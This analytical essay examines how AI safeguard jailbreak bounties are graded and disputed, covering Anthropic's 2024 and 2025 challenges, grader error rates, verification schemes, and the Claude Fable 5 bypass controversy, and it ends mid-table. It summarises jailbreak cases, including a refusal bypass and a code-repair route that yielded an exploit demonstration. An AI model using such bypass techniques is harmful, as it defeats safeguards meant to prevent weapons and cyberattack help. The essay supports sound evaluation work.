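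A developer that offers a bounty for breaking its safeguards would probably want to hear about flaws that fall short of a win, and would probably pay for those reports. Whether it should then announce that nobody won depends on whether the public would take this to mean that the safeguards were secure.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened the public challenge on 3 February, the day it released the paper. Anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. An automated grader, which occasionally made mistakes, decided whether an answer was detailed enough.

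VentureBeat reported at the launch that a fault in the interface let entrants, including the prolific jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, move through the levels without jailbreaking the model. It added that nobody had yet broken the model by Anthropic's definition. Ignoring these advances was clearly correct, because the fault only let entrants see the next question, whereas the software mistake in the 2024 test had given entrants dangerous text.

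The fault makes the record a little harder to interpret, because Anthropic's account of the results doesn't mention it and readers can't tell whether the company's figures include the people who used it. Pliny later called for Anthropic to release the data it had collected, according to Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of a podcast interview. Publishing everything would have let outsiders recount the results but would also have given them working jailbreaks and the dangerous answers.

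Anthropic initially offered no money. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who complained that the company was having the community do its work "with no reward". Anthropic announced its two prizes on 5 February, two days after the test began.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but this is less impressive because there was no prize for two of those days. Four entrants cleared all eight over the sixth and seventh days.

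On 9 February Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that someone had broken through every level but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found", as The Decoder (2025) reported. On 13 February Anthropic announced that there had been one. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since the universal jailbreak may have arrived after Leike wrote, or the company may still have been checking it. But a news report based only on the first statement would have described another contest in which the safeguard survived.

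### The four entries that cleared every level

| Entrant | Anthropic's verdict | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as a team | Universal | $20,000 |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline | Part of an extra $25,000 |
| Valen Tagliabue, the first to clear all eight levels | Not universal | $10,000 |
| Andres Aldana | Not universal | Part of an extra $25,000 |

Anthropic judged Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes on some questions and, on the last question, worked only if the entrant supplied parts of the answer. Having to supply parts of the answer is a strong reason to mark an entry down, because a novice wouldn't know them. Having to change the prompt is a more debatable reason, because an attacker who can get a dangerous answer by rewriting a prompt for ten minutes will presumably do so.

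Anthropic said much less about Tagliabue's and Aldana's entries. It accepted that both had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, but found that their jailbreaks didn't meet the contest guidelines' criteria for universality. HackerOne adds that they passed the levels with several individual jailbreaks.

HackerOne also describes a universal jailbreak more narrowly than Anthropic does, as a technique that lets people get past the defences consistently with "a single input". Anthropic calls universal jailbreaks prompting strategies, and a strategy can involve different wording for each question. Anthropic marked Senft-Grupp down for "nontrivial modifications", which suggests it would have tolerated trivial ones. Neither company has said whether Ismailov and Asanova used exactly the same prompt on every question.

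The number of winners therefore ranges from none to four:

| What counts as a win | Winners | What Anthropic could have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers to all eight questions, by any means | Four | Four entrants defeated the safeguard |
| One technique, with substantial changes and some prior knowledge allowed | Two | Two entrants found universal jailbreaks |
| One technique, with at most minor changes | One | One entrant found a universal jailbreak |
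| One prompt, reused word for word | One or none | Possibly that nobody found a universal jailbreak |

All four announcements would have described the same week of attacks on the same classifiers.

The case for counting all four is that an attacker only needs the answers, however many techniques that takes. Sharma and colleagues added up each entrant's reports in the 2024 test because, as they noted, people can combine jailbreaks in practice. On this view, Tagliabue and Aldana defeated the safeguard as thoroughly as the winning team did.

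The argument against counting a separate trick for each question is that the eight questions are only a sample of what an attacker would have to ask. Someone who has found eight separate tricks might need another week of work for a ninth question, while someone with a universal jailbreak can probably ask it right away. This is a good reason to treat a universal jailbreak as more serious, but a weaker reason to leave the other jailbreaks out of the result, because an attacker who can find eight tricks may be able to find more.

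### Generous prizes and a separate verdict

Anthropic paid $25,000 more than the $30,000 it had promised. The extra money went to Senft-Grupp and Aldana, who were owed nothing under the announced terms. The company said it wanted to recognise the effort their jailbreaks had taken.

The extra payments are evidence against the common suspicion that sponsors grade strictly to save money. They are weaker evidence that the verdicts were fair, because an extra $25,000 is trivial for Anthropic, while the number of universal jailbreaks it announces could affect its reputation and sales. A sponsor could pay generously and still define defeat narrowly.

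The best evidence that Anthropic graded honestly is that it announced a universal jailbreak at all. Ten days earlier, it had published a paper presenting these classifiers as a promising defence. The line between minor and substantial changes was vague, so the company could have called the winning team's entry borderline too, with little risk of an outsider proving it wrong. It has also been fairly candid since. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the company's first classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, which concedes that they didn't.

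Anthropic set the requirement for a universal jailbreak before it saw the entries. VentureBeat reported at the launch that entrants should use one jailbreak to beat all eight levels. The borderline category came later, when Anthropic tried to classify an entry that the announced prizes didn't cover.

### What the absence of a winner showed in 2024

The public challenge makes it possible to estimate how informative the earlier null result was. If every entrant in 2024 had the same chance, *p*, of finding a universal jailbreak, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that all 183 would fail was (1 − *p*)^183. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.6%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on *p*.

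The null result is good evidence that fewer than one entrant in 20 could break the prototype, but it is compatible with a rate of one in 70. At that rate, a thousand similar people might have included more than a dozen winners.

The public challenge suggests what a realistic success rate might be. Of the 339 participants Anthropic counted, one found a universal jailbreak (counting the winning team as one entrant) and four cleared every level.

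| Result in the public challenge | Rate per participant | Chance that 183 people at that rate would all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak: 1 in 339 | 0.3% | 58% |
| All eight levels cleared: 4 in 339 | 1.2% | 11% |

The Anthropic team required a single jailbreak for all ten questions in 2024, so the 58% figure is more relevant. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the system broken in February, the 2024 test would still have ended without a winner more often than not, so the lack of a winner isn't strong evidence that the prototype was unbreakable.

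This calculation makes three assumptions, one of which is certainly false: that the entrants in the two tests were similar, that their attempts were independent, and that the two systems were comparable.

The two tests probably drew different kinds of entrants. Anthropic selected the 2024 entrants partly for skill, while anyone could join the public challenge. But the figure of 339 includes only people who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people tried the challenge and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Four successes among all of them is a rate of 0.03%, and at that rate a group of 183 people would all fail about 95% of the time. Whom to count as a participant affects the answer more than most of the other choices do.

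The attempts were also probably not independent. Entrants who read the same forums will try many of the same techniques, so if one entrant fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Schneier makes this complaint about adding up hours of uncontrolled analysis. The 183 people therefore provide less evidence than 183 independent attempts would.

The systems were not comparable. The prototype was too strict to release as a product, and its questions covered four kinds of weapon, while the challenge's eight questions covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic doesn't say how often the system in the challenge refused harmless requests, but it presented the challenge together with improved classifiers that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals. The calculation can therefore show only how easily a test of this size could miss a weakness, not how strong the prototype was.

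The prototype looks stronger when the tests are compared by hours worked. The 339 participants in the public challenge spent about 3,700 hours on it, or 11 hours each, less than half the average in 2024. If the chance of success depends on hours worked, and the challenge's one universal jailbreak sets the rate, the 4,720 hours spent on the prototype would produce no winner about 28% of the time. If the four entrants who cleared every level set the rate instead, that figure drops below 1%. One success is a very weak basis for a rate, but these numbers do suggest that the prototype was harder to break than the system in the challenge, which would be unsurprising because it refused nearly half of all requests.

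The distribution of partial scores is better evidence than the null result. It shows that no report got fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and that some questions were far easier to jailbreak than others. An engineer could use both findings, and a regulator could compare them with the next version's scores. Both findings depend on the sponsor's rubric, but not on its threshold for a universal jailbreak.

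### How to settle a dispute about the definition

A sponsor could prevent much of the argument by publishing a more exact criterion before the contest. For the February challenge, that would have meant stating how far a prompt could change between questions, whether entrants could supply parts of an answer, and how the judge would treat faults in the surrounding software. Publishing these rules would not help anyone build a weapon.

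Anthropic had guidelines for the challenge. But its next round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, was worded more loosely, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about a case like Senft-Grupp's.

Applying a fixed criterion would still require some judgement, and a second judge could show how much. Someone who didn't know Anthropic's verdicts could have used the written rule to sort the four successful entries into groups, which would have taken far less time than running the contest. If the second judge's groups had matched Anthropic's, critics would have had little reason to suspect the sponsor. If not, the two judges could have published how many entries they disagreed about and which part of the rule caused the disagreement.

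Whether the rule was the right one depends on how many steps a real attacker needs help with, how much skill the attacker has and whether failed attempts would attract attention, so two judges could agree perfectly without settling it. People who disagree about those things will keep disagreeing about whether four entrants defeated Anthropic's classifiers or only one did. The sponsor can make the disagreement easier to discuss by publishing the count under several definitions of a win, as Sharma and colleagues partly did by reporting their results at two levels of detail.

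## Whether a verdict can be checked when the answers are dangerous

People who agree on what counts as a win still have to trust the judge, unless they can check the verdict themselves. In some contests, checking is easy. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of very large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash to anyone who could find the primes. The company had generated the numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so not even the sponsor knew the primes.

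The contest ended in 2007, but people kept working on the list. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, anyone could confirm this with a single division. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, prints the 260-digit number and both factors. The factors end in 581 and 379, which multiply to 220,199, and RSA-260 also ends in 199. A computer can check the other 257 digits instantly. Lu said almost nothing about his method, except to claim, perhaps as a joke, that he had used pencil and paper, but the result could be checked without trusting him.

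Judging whether a jailbreak worked requires an answer key that would be dangerous to publish, so the sponsor keeps it secret and the public can't redo the grading.

### How Claude graded the public challenge

Claude graded the answers in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, in which four entrants cleared all eight levels. Anthropic prompted Claude to compare each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards and decide whether the two shared enough detail.

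Anthropic later reviewed the grader's records and published the errors it found. Claude had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on question four. About 1% of the refused submissions on question four would have passed if Anthropic had decoded disguised answers more thoroughly and used a grading model without safety training. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

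It isn't clear what most of those changes were. Refusals made up only about 1% of all submissions, so the refusals on question four that should have been passes were at most 0.01% of the total and explain very little of the 0.26%.

The 0.26% error rate is an average over all submissions, most of which had no bearing on who won. The first question was passed by 339 people, but only six passed the seventh, and four of those passed the eighth. Suppose entrants made 10,000 submissions, of which 20 were on question eight. (Anthropic hasn't published either number.) The grader could have got all 20 wrong and still had an error rate of only 0.2%. An entrant wrongly failed on question one could run the grader again and lose a few minutes, but an entrant wrongly failed on question eight in the last hour could lose $20,000.

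Anthropic seems to have understood this, because it regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed question seven but not question eight. It didn't publish what it found, but it named only four winners, so presumably neither person had passed question eight. The regrade is better evidence about the result than the average, but outsiders can't check it either.

Anthropic calculated the 0.26% by comparing the grader with an improved version of itself, not with a chemist. If Claude regularly passed answers that sounded right but would fail in a laboratory, the improved version would probably pass them too, and the figure would not reflect those errors.

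Even good automated graders seem to make too many mistakes to pick winners alone. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested several against human labels. On one dataset, the best grader matched the human labels on 92.3% of answers and passed 5.8% of the answers that people had failed. If 100 people entered a bounty and two deserved to win, a grader with that error rate would pass about six of the other 98, so most of its winners would not deserve to win.

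A sponsor can catch those mistakes by reading every entry that the grader passes. But if it reads only those, it will correct wrong passes, which hurt the sponsor, but miss wrong failures, which hurt entrants. Anthropic's regrading of the two near misses was a useful check for wrong failures.

The choice of grader can also greatly change the result. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) graded the same 900 answers against the same rubric with different models, and the measured success rate was 24.8% or 1.0%, depending on the grader. The low figure came from small models, and Claude is much more capable, so Anthropic's grader is probably not that unreliable. Still, a sponsor that doesn't name its grading model omits a detail that could decide the contest.

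### The rubric behind the 2024 test

Anthropic's private 2024 test used an explicit rubric instead. To build it, Sharma and colleagues took five answers to each question, all generated without safeguards. A language model listed the key topics in each answer, usually 8 to 18, then merged the five lists and kept the topics that most of the answers shared.

The pass mark was half of an average unguarded answer's score. An unguarded answer usually covered about two-thirds of the merged list, so an entrant needed to cover only about a third to pass. If the list had 12 topics, the average unguarded answer would cover eight, and an entrant would need four.

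A topic count is easier to check than Claude's overall impression in the public challenge, because anyone with the list of topics can repeat it. But an answer can mention a topic without giving usable instructions. In their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues added a final step in which a model checked whether the answer addressed the question. They found that keeping this step separate from the counting let fewer harmless answers through. They didn't use the step in the bounty, where it might have caught some of the answers that merely repeated key words.

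The rubric also can't be more accurate than the model that produced it. If the unguarded model makes the same mistake in most of its five answers, the mistake can become a key topic, and an entrant who gets correct information out of the guarded model won't earn that point. Only an expert who could read the rubric would notice the mistake.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the rubric

A sponsor can prove that it didn't alter a secret rubric during the contest by publishing a cryptographic hash of it beforehand. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string. After the contest, anyone the sponsor trusts with the rubric can run the function on it and compare the result with the published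 string.

The file should contain everything that affects the verdict, including the questions, the pass mark, and the grading model's version and instructions. It should also contain a long random number. Otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short file, such as a list of five questions, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

The sponsor must also commit to a single rubric. If it published hashes of ten rubrics, it could wait for the entries and then reveal whichever rubric failed them all. It could still correct a mistake partway through by publishing a new hash and an explanation, so that entrants would know when the rules changed.

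Publishing a hash takes almost no effort and reveals nothing dangerous, so there seems to be little reason not to do it. But a hash can't show that the rubric was fair, because a sponsor could commit in advance to a rubric that no answer would satisfy.

It also leaves room for argument over how to apply the rubric. *The Missing Compliance Class* found that, even with the same grader, rulings made after labelling about how to read the rubric changed the share of answers counted as non-refusals by 16.3 percentage points. The hardest decision in Anthropic's public challenge was how much an entrant could change a prompt between questions. A hash of a vague rule on this would have proved that the wording hadn't changed, but it wouldn't have settled which changes to a prompt were allowed.

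### Giving the answer key to someone else

Someone who knows the subject and doesn't work for the sponsor has to read the rubric to find out whether it is fair. A government institute or a biosecurity organisation could hold the answer key, regrade the entries and announce whether it agreed with the sponsor.

A custodian that only stored the file would provide little more assurance than a hash. If it reviewed the rubric before the contest, it could object that the pass mark was too high or that a real attacker wouldn't need the answer to one of the questions. It could also write the questions itself, without showing them to the developer.

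That last arrangement would solve a problem that honest grading can't. A developer that knows the questions can train its classifier on them, perhaps unintentionally, and the safeguard would then do better in the contest than against an attacker who asked something else. The developer runs the model, so it could still read the questions in its logs once entrants typed them in. But this wouldn't matter if it had to leave the safeguard unchanged until the contest ended, as Anthropic did in its public challenge.

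The obvious drawback is that more people would have the answer key. But Anthropic has already shown rubrics to HackerOne's staff and, in later rounds, to entrants. Cunningham and colleagues also thank Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, so the company already works with government institutes that could hold the key.

The custodian would also have to keep the key up to date. Newer models give more detailed answers, so a pass mark based on an old model's answers gradually becomes too easy. Rebuilding the key by Anthropic's method requires an up-to-date model without safeguards, which the custodian would probably have to borrow from the developer. The developer could then influence the key by choosing which model to lend, though an expert custodian could correct the answers by hand.

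### Asking about something harmless

A sponsor could also ask questions whose answers are safe to publish. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects, and says it can adapt the technique to any topic. Its example is a list that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. For a contest, it could build a classifier that also blocks mustard recipes, and pay people to get one.

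Anthropic could then publish the answers, the rubric and the grades, and anyone who can cook could check the grades. It might still have to withhold the winning prompts, because a technique that gets past the mustard classifier might also get past the one for mustard gas.

The result would be weak evidence of how well the real safeguard works. The underlying model isn't trained to refuse mustard recipes, and the classifier would have been trained on different examples. Difficulty varied a lot even among the 2024 weapons questions, so a score on recipes would be a poor guide to a score on pathogens.

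Stand-in questions would be more useful for testing the judge. Outsiders could see how much detail the sponsor demands, how it treats a reworded prompt, and whether its automated grader distinguishes a working recipe from a list of ingredients. A sponsor could still judge secret answers more strictly, but it would then be departing from a standard it had shown in public.

Anthropic has published a little of what outsiders would need to check its grading. Sharma and colleagues describe their ten weapons questions as "non-infohazardous" and print one of them with its rubric. Milder questions make the grading easier to check but the result less relevant to the questions an attacker would most want answered.

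### Grading inside sealed hardware

It may also be possible to grade dangerous answers without anyone having to read them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory so that not even the machine's owner can read or alter what happens inside. Their system works in four steps:

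1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the grading code.
2. The auditor and the developer each send their files to the sealed environment in encrypted form, so the auditor never sees the model and the developer never sees the questions.
3. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. The hardware signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the record goes into a public log.

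Users can later get a signed confirmation that the model answering them is the one that earned the score.

Schnabl and colleagues intended their design for standard benchmarks, but a bounty could use it too. The rubric, the grading model and the entrant's transcript would go into a sealed environment, and only the verdict would come out. If the model under attack also ran in a sealed environment, each answer could carry a signature, so entrants couldn't forge answers and the developer couldn't deny them. In the 2024 test, by contrast, entrants supplied message numbers that Anthropic looked up in its own records. The signature would also identify the version of the safeguard under attack, so a sponsor couldn't quietly test a stricter version than the one it sold.

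The prototype is a long way from this. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, about 100 times more slowly than a graphics processor would, and at almost 22 times the cost. Schnabl and colleagues think that sealed environments with graphics processors could bring the extra cost down to about five times. When they wrote, though, those environments couldn't spread a model across several processors, as the largest commercial models require.

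Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, which for the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which signature to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the confidential files. That risk might be acceptable for an ordinary benchmark, though leaking a rubric about pathogens would be worse than a disputed verdict.

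Even perfect hardware would prove only that a particular grader had reached a particular verdict, not that the verdict was correct. It would have signed both the 24.8% and the 1.0% from the grader comparison.

### Two judges who work separately

A simpler way to find out how much a verdict depends on the judge is to have two people grade every entry, without either of them knowing the other's verdict or the sponsor's. Suppose they grade 40 entries in an invented bounty:

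| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A passes** | 6 | 3 |
| **Judge A fails** | 3 | 28 |

The judges agree on 34 of the 40 entries, or 85%. But they would often agree by chance, because each passes only nine entries (22.5%) and fails the rest. Two judges who passed entries at random at that rate would both pass about 5% of them (0.225 × 0.225) and both fail about 60% (0.775 × 0.775), so they would agree about 65% of the time.

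Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what luck would produce and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The estimate is quite uncertain because it is based on only 40 entries, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.25 to 0.89.

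The disagreement is clearer among the 12 entries that at least one judge passed, because both judges passed only six of them. The sponsor could announce six winners if it required both judges to pass an entry, 12 if it required only one of them to, or nine if it had hired a single judge. A third judge could settle the six disputed entries, but the sponsor should still publish the four numbers in the table, which reveal nothing hazardous.

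Percent agreement is even more misleading when hardly anyone wins. If two judges each passed one entry out of 40 and chose different ones, the sponsor could truthfully report 95% agreement, even though the judges disagreed about every entry that either of them passed. Kappa would be slightly below zero.

People and automated graders disagree badly on hard cases. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 answers without seeing the verdicts of an automated grader, which had judged each answer five times. On the 341 answers where the grader's five judgements were split, the person agreed with it 56% of the time, which is about what chance would produce (kappa 0.01). On a sample of 80 answers where the grader had been unanimous, they agreed 79% of the time. Across all 618 answers, the person counted 494 successful attacks and the grader counted 402.

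The sample deliberately included many difficult answers, so these figures exaggerate how often the automated labels and the person would disagree in general. Because only one person labelled the answers, it is also impossible to tell whether the automated labels were too strict or the person was too lenient. But the outcome of a bounty often depends on difficult answers, and a second human judge would at least show whether people agree about them.

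Double judging mainly tests whether the written rule is clear enough for different people to apply it the same way, not whether their verdicts are correct. This also helps the sponsor, which can rewrite an unclear rule before the next round.

### What developers have adopted

No AI developer appears to have announced any of these five remedies for a safeguard bounty. The March 2026 terms of Anthropic's standing programme mention an internal rubric and a confidential set of questions, but no hash, outside custodian or second judge. OpenAI hasn't described how it grades answers, so it could be using some of them privately. Anthropic's earlier rounds did include a few partial equivalents:

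| Remedy | Nearest equivalent in Anthropic's bounties | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the rubric | None announced | A published string and someone allowed to check it |
| Outside custody of the key | HackerOne's staff graded with the rubrics in 2024 | Independence from the sponsor and expertise in weapons |
| Stand-in questions | "Non-infohazardous" questions in 2024, one of them published with its rubric | Published answers and grades for a whole contest |
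| Sealed hardware | None announced | Hardware that can run the largest models |
| Two blind judges | Anthropic reran the grading on some reports in 2024 | A second judge with independent views |

For reports that had reached the pass mark on at least two questions, Sharma and colleagues retrieved the original exchanges and graded them again by the same process to confirm that they matched what the entrant had submitted. This could expose a forged transcript, but if the process had scored a genuine answer wrongly the first time, it would probably do so again.

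## Whether outside testers reach different verdicts

No developer seems to have appointed a formal second judge for its bounty, but outsiders often volunteer a second opinion. Several did so for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, Anthropic had reported a bounty with no winning entry, a well-known jailbreaker had claimed to have broken the model, and the US government had restricted it because researchers at Amazon had reported a bypass. They were all assessing the same safeguards, but they used different definitions of a jailbreak.

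### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says an external bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. That is a little over a fifth of the 4,720 hours Anthropic's researchers estimated for their 2024 test. The post doesn't give the number of entrants, the prizes or the scores of the best losing entries, so outsiders can't estimate how easily a bounty of this size could have missed a weakness.

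Hired testers hadn't found a universal jailbreak either, at least on long tasks in which the model works as an agent. But Anthropic added that Britain's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial test. This is probably more informative than the bounty result, because a skilled team got part of the way in little time. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which was still true, but it left out the institute's progress.

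The definition had also become harder for an attacker to meet. A footnote to the launch post defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (software that runs the model) that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". On a literal reading, a technique that worked on nine requests out of ten wouldn't qualify, although it would have met the definitions in both of Anthropic's earlier papers. The statement of 12 June requires a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, and a post of 30 June requires one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. The changes may just be loose drafting, since no published dispute depended on them, but a bounty entrant would still want to know which version applied.

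### The jailbreak that Anthropic didn't count

Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, who had taken part in Anthropic's 2025 challenge, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company holds that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had overcome the model's conversational refusals without disabling the separate classifiers.

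Part of this dispute is factual. Anthropic said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Outsiders can't check where an answer came from without Anthropic's logs, but a cryptographic signature on each answer, as in the sealed-hardware proposal, would have settled that question. Checking whether the information was harmless would take an expert who could read the full answers, and SecurityWeek mentions no outside review.

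The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as defeating a safeguard. Anthropic lists refusal training among Fable 5's safety mechanisms, so someone who gets past the refusals has defeated a safeguard, even if it isn't the most important one. Pliny could be right that the model answered questions it should have refused, even if Anthropic is right that the answers wouldn't help anyone do serious harm. Both had something to gain from their version, since Pliny is known for breaking new models and Anthropic had just put this one on sale.

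### What Amazon's researchers found

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

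Anthropic had already shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

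Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the report similarly but adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic's first statement mentions an exploit. She may have described the same code differently, because a script that tests a repair can also demonstrate the flaw.

The administration's account was much more alarming. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes anything that serious.

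Anthropic tested whether weaker models could match Fable 5's results. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to a Mythos-level model.

This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report wouldn't have helped an attacker much, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. To learn whether the technique gave access to abilities that only Mythos has, someone would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did that.

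Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block only after Amazon's researchers had written their report, so they couldn't have consulted it. In that list, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and fixing simple or known flaws as benign. Exploit development is in a higher-risk category that the classifiers are supposed to block. By this standard, most of Amazon's findings look minor, but the one exploit demonstration arguably doesn't. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in its "minor" category.

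Moussouris was even more lenient than Anthropic. She said the behaviour wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find, fix and test flaws, and that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that, by the company's own count, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, the drawback Moussouris had warned about.

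### What each party counted, and what it stood to gain

| Party | What it counted as a jailbreak | Verdict on Fable 5 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bypass of the core safeguards that gives meaningful help with a high-risk activity | A minor bypass; no universal jailbreak | Sells the model |
| Pliny | Answers on subjects that the safeguards should restrict | Broken soon after launch | Reputation for breaking new models |
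| Amazon | No public definition | Serious enough to tell officials | Major investor in Anthropic; offers its models through a cloud service |
| US government | No public definition; officials objected to access to Mythos-level abilities | A national security threat, until it lifted the controls | National security; a long-running dispute with Anthropic |
| Katie Moussouris | Something beyond ordinary defensive work | No bypass | Chosen by Anthropic; opposes export controls on defensive security work |

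Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes its report more credible, since an investor has little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in a product it has a stake in. But Amazon hasn't explained what it thought the flaw showed. A spokesperson said that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. That suggests officials approached Amazon, whereas Axios's sources say Amazon called the officials.

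Moussouris isn't a neutral judge either. Anthropic chose to show her the paper, and she had spent years helping to renegotiate international export rules that had unintentionally covered defensive security work. In July, she also argued against "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders. Her opposition to the controls was therefore predictable. Her account of what the researchers did is more useful, because Amazon could contradict it if it were wrong. She also sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, the department she was criticising.

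Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the export controls, and more than 100 security professionals signed it, according to The Record. Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who shared her concern hadn't yet read the paper. The letter is good evidence that many experts opposed the controls, but it adds little evidence about the safeguards.

The government and Anthropic seem to have been asking different questions. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a threat because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. If the worry is that people can bypass the safeguards on an exceptionally capable model, showing that weaker models can find the same few flaws does little to address it. But a bypass that gives access only to routine abilities isn't much of a threat, and officials didn't publish evidence that this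 one gave access to more.

Officials also did not publish a standard that Anthropic could have met. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem, which is partly a complaint about Anthropic's attitude. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, given the administration's open hostility to the company. An outside judge that can overrule a developer but keeps its criterion secret can be just as hard to check as the developer.

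### What CAISI is said to have found

According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own statement. CyberScoop also attributes its report of the testing to Anthropic.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that had led the government to restrict the model. Their opinion would be the best outside support for Anthropic's verdict, since CAISI has no model to sell and belongs to the department that imposed the controls. But Anthropic's one-sentence summary is a poor substitute for CAISI's own account, because outsiders don't know how long CAISI tested, what its testers tried or whether they had reservations.

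The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the two models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. So the model's return doesn't show that the government had come to agree with Anthropic about the jailbreak.

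### A test that no developer commissioned

For most of these verdicts, Anthropic hired the testers, chose the reviewer or reported the result. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is more independent. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on several developers' models and used their own questions, rubrics and definition of a universal jailbreak.

The test used 1,500 attacks that combined 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of the attacks, 1,000 were random combinations, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. Each attack was first tried on eight requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it succeeded on at least half of the requests in an area, it was tried on another 24 there. If it again succeeded on at least half, it was tried on the area's full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 54 of the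 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
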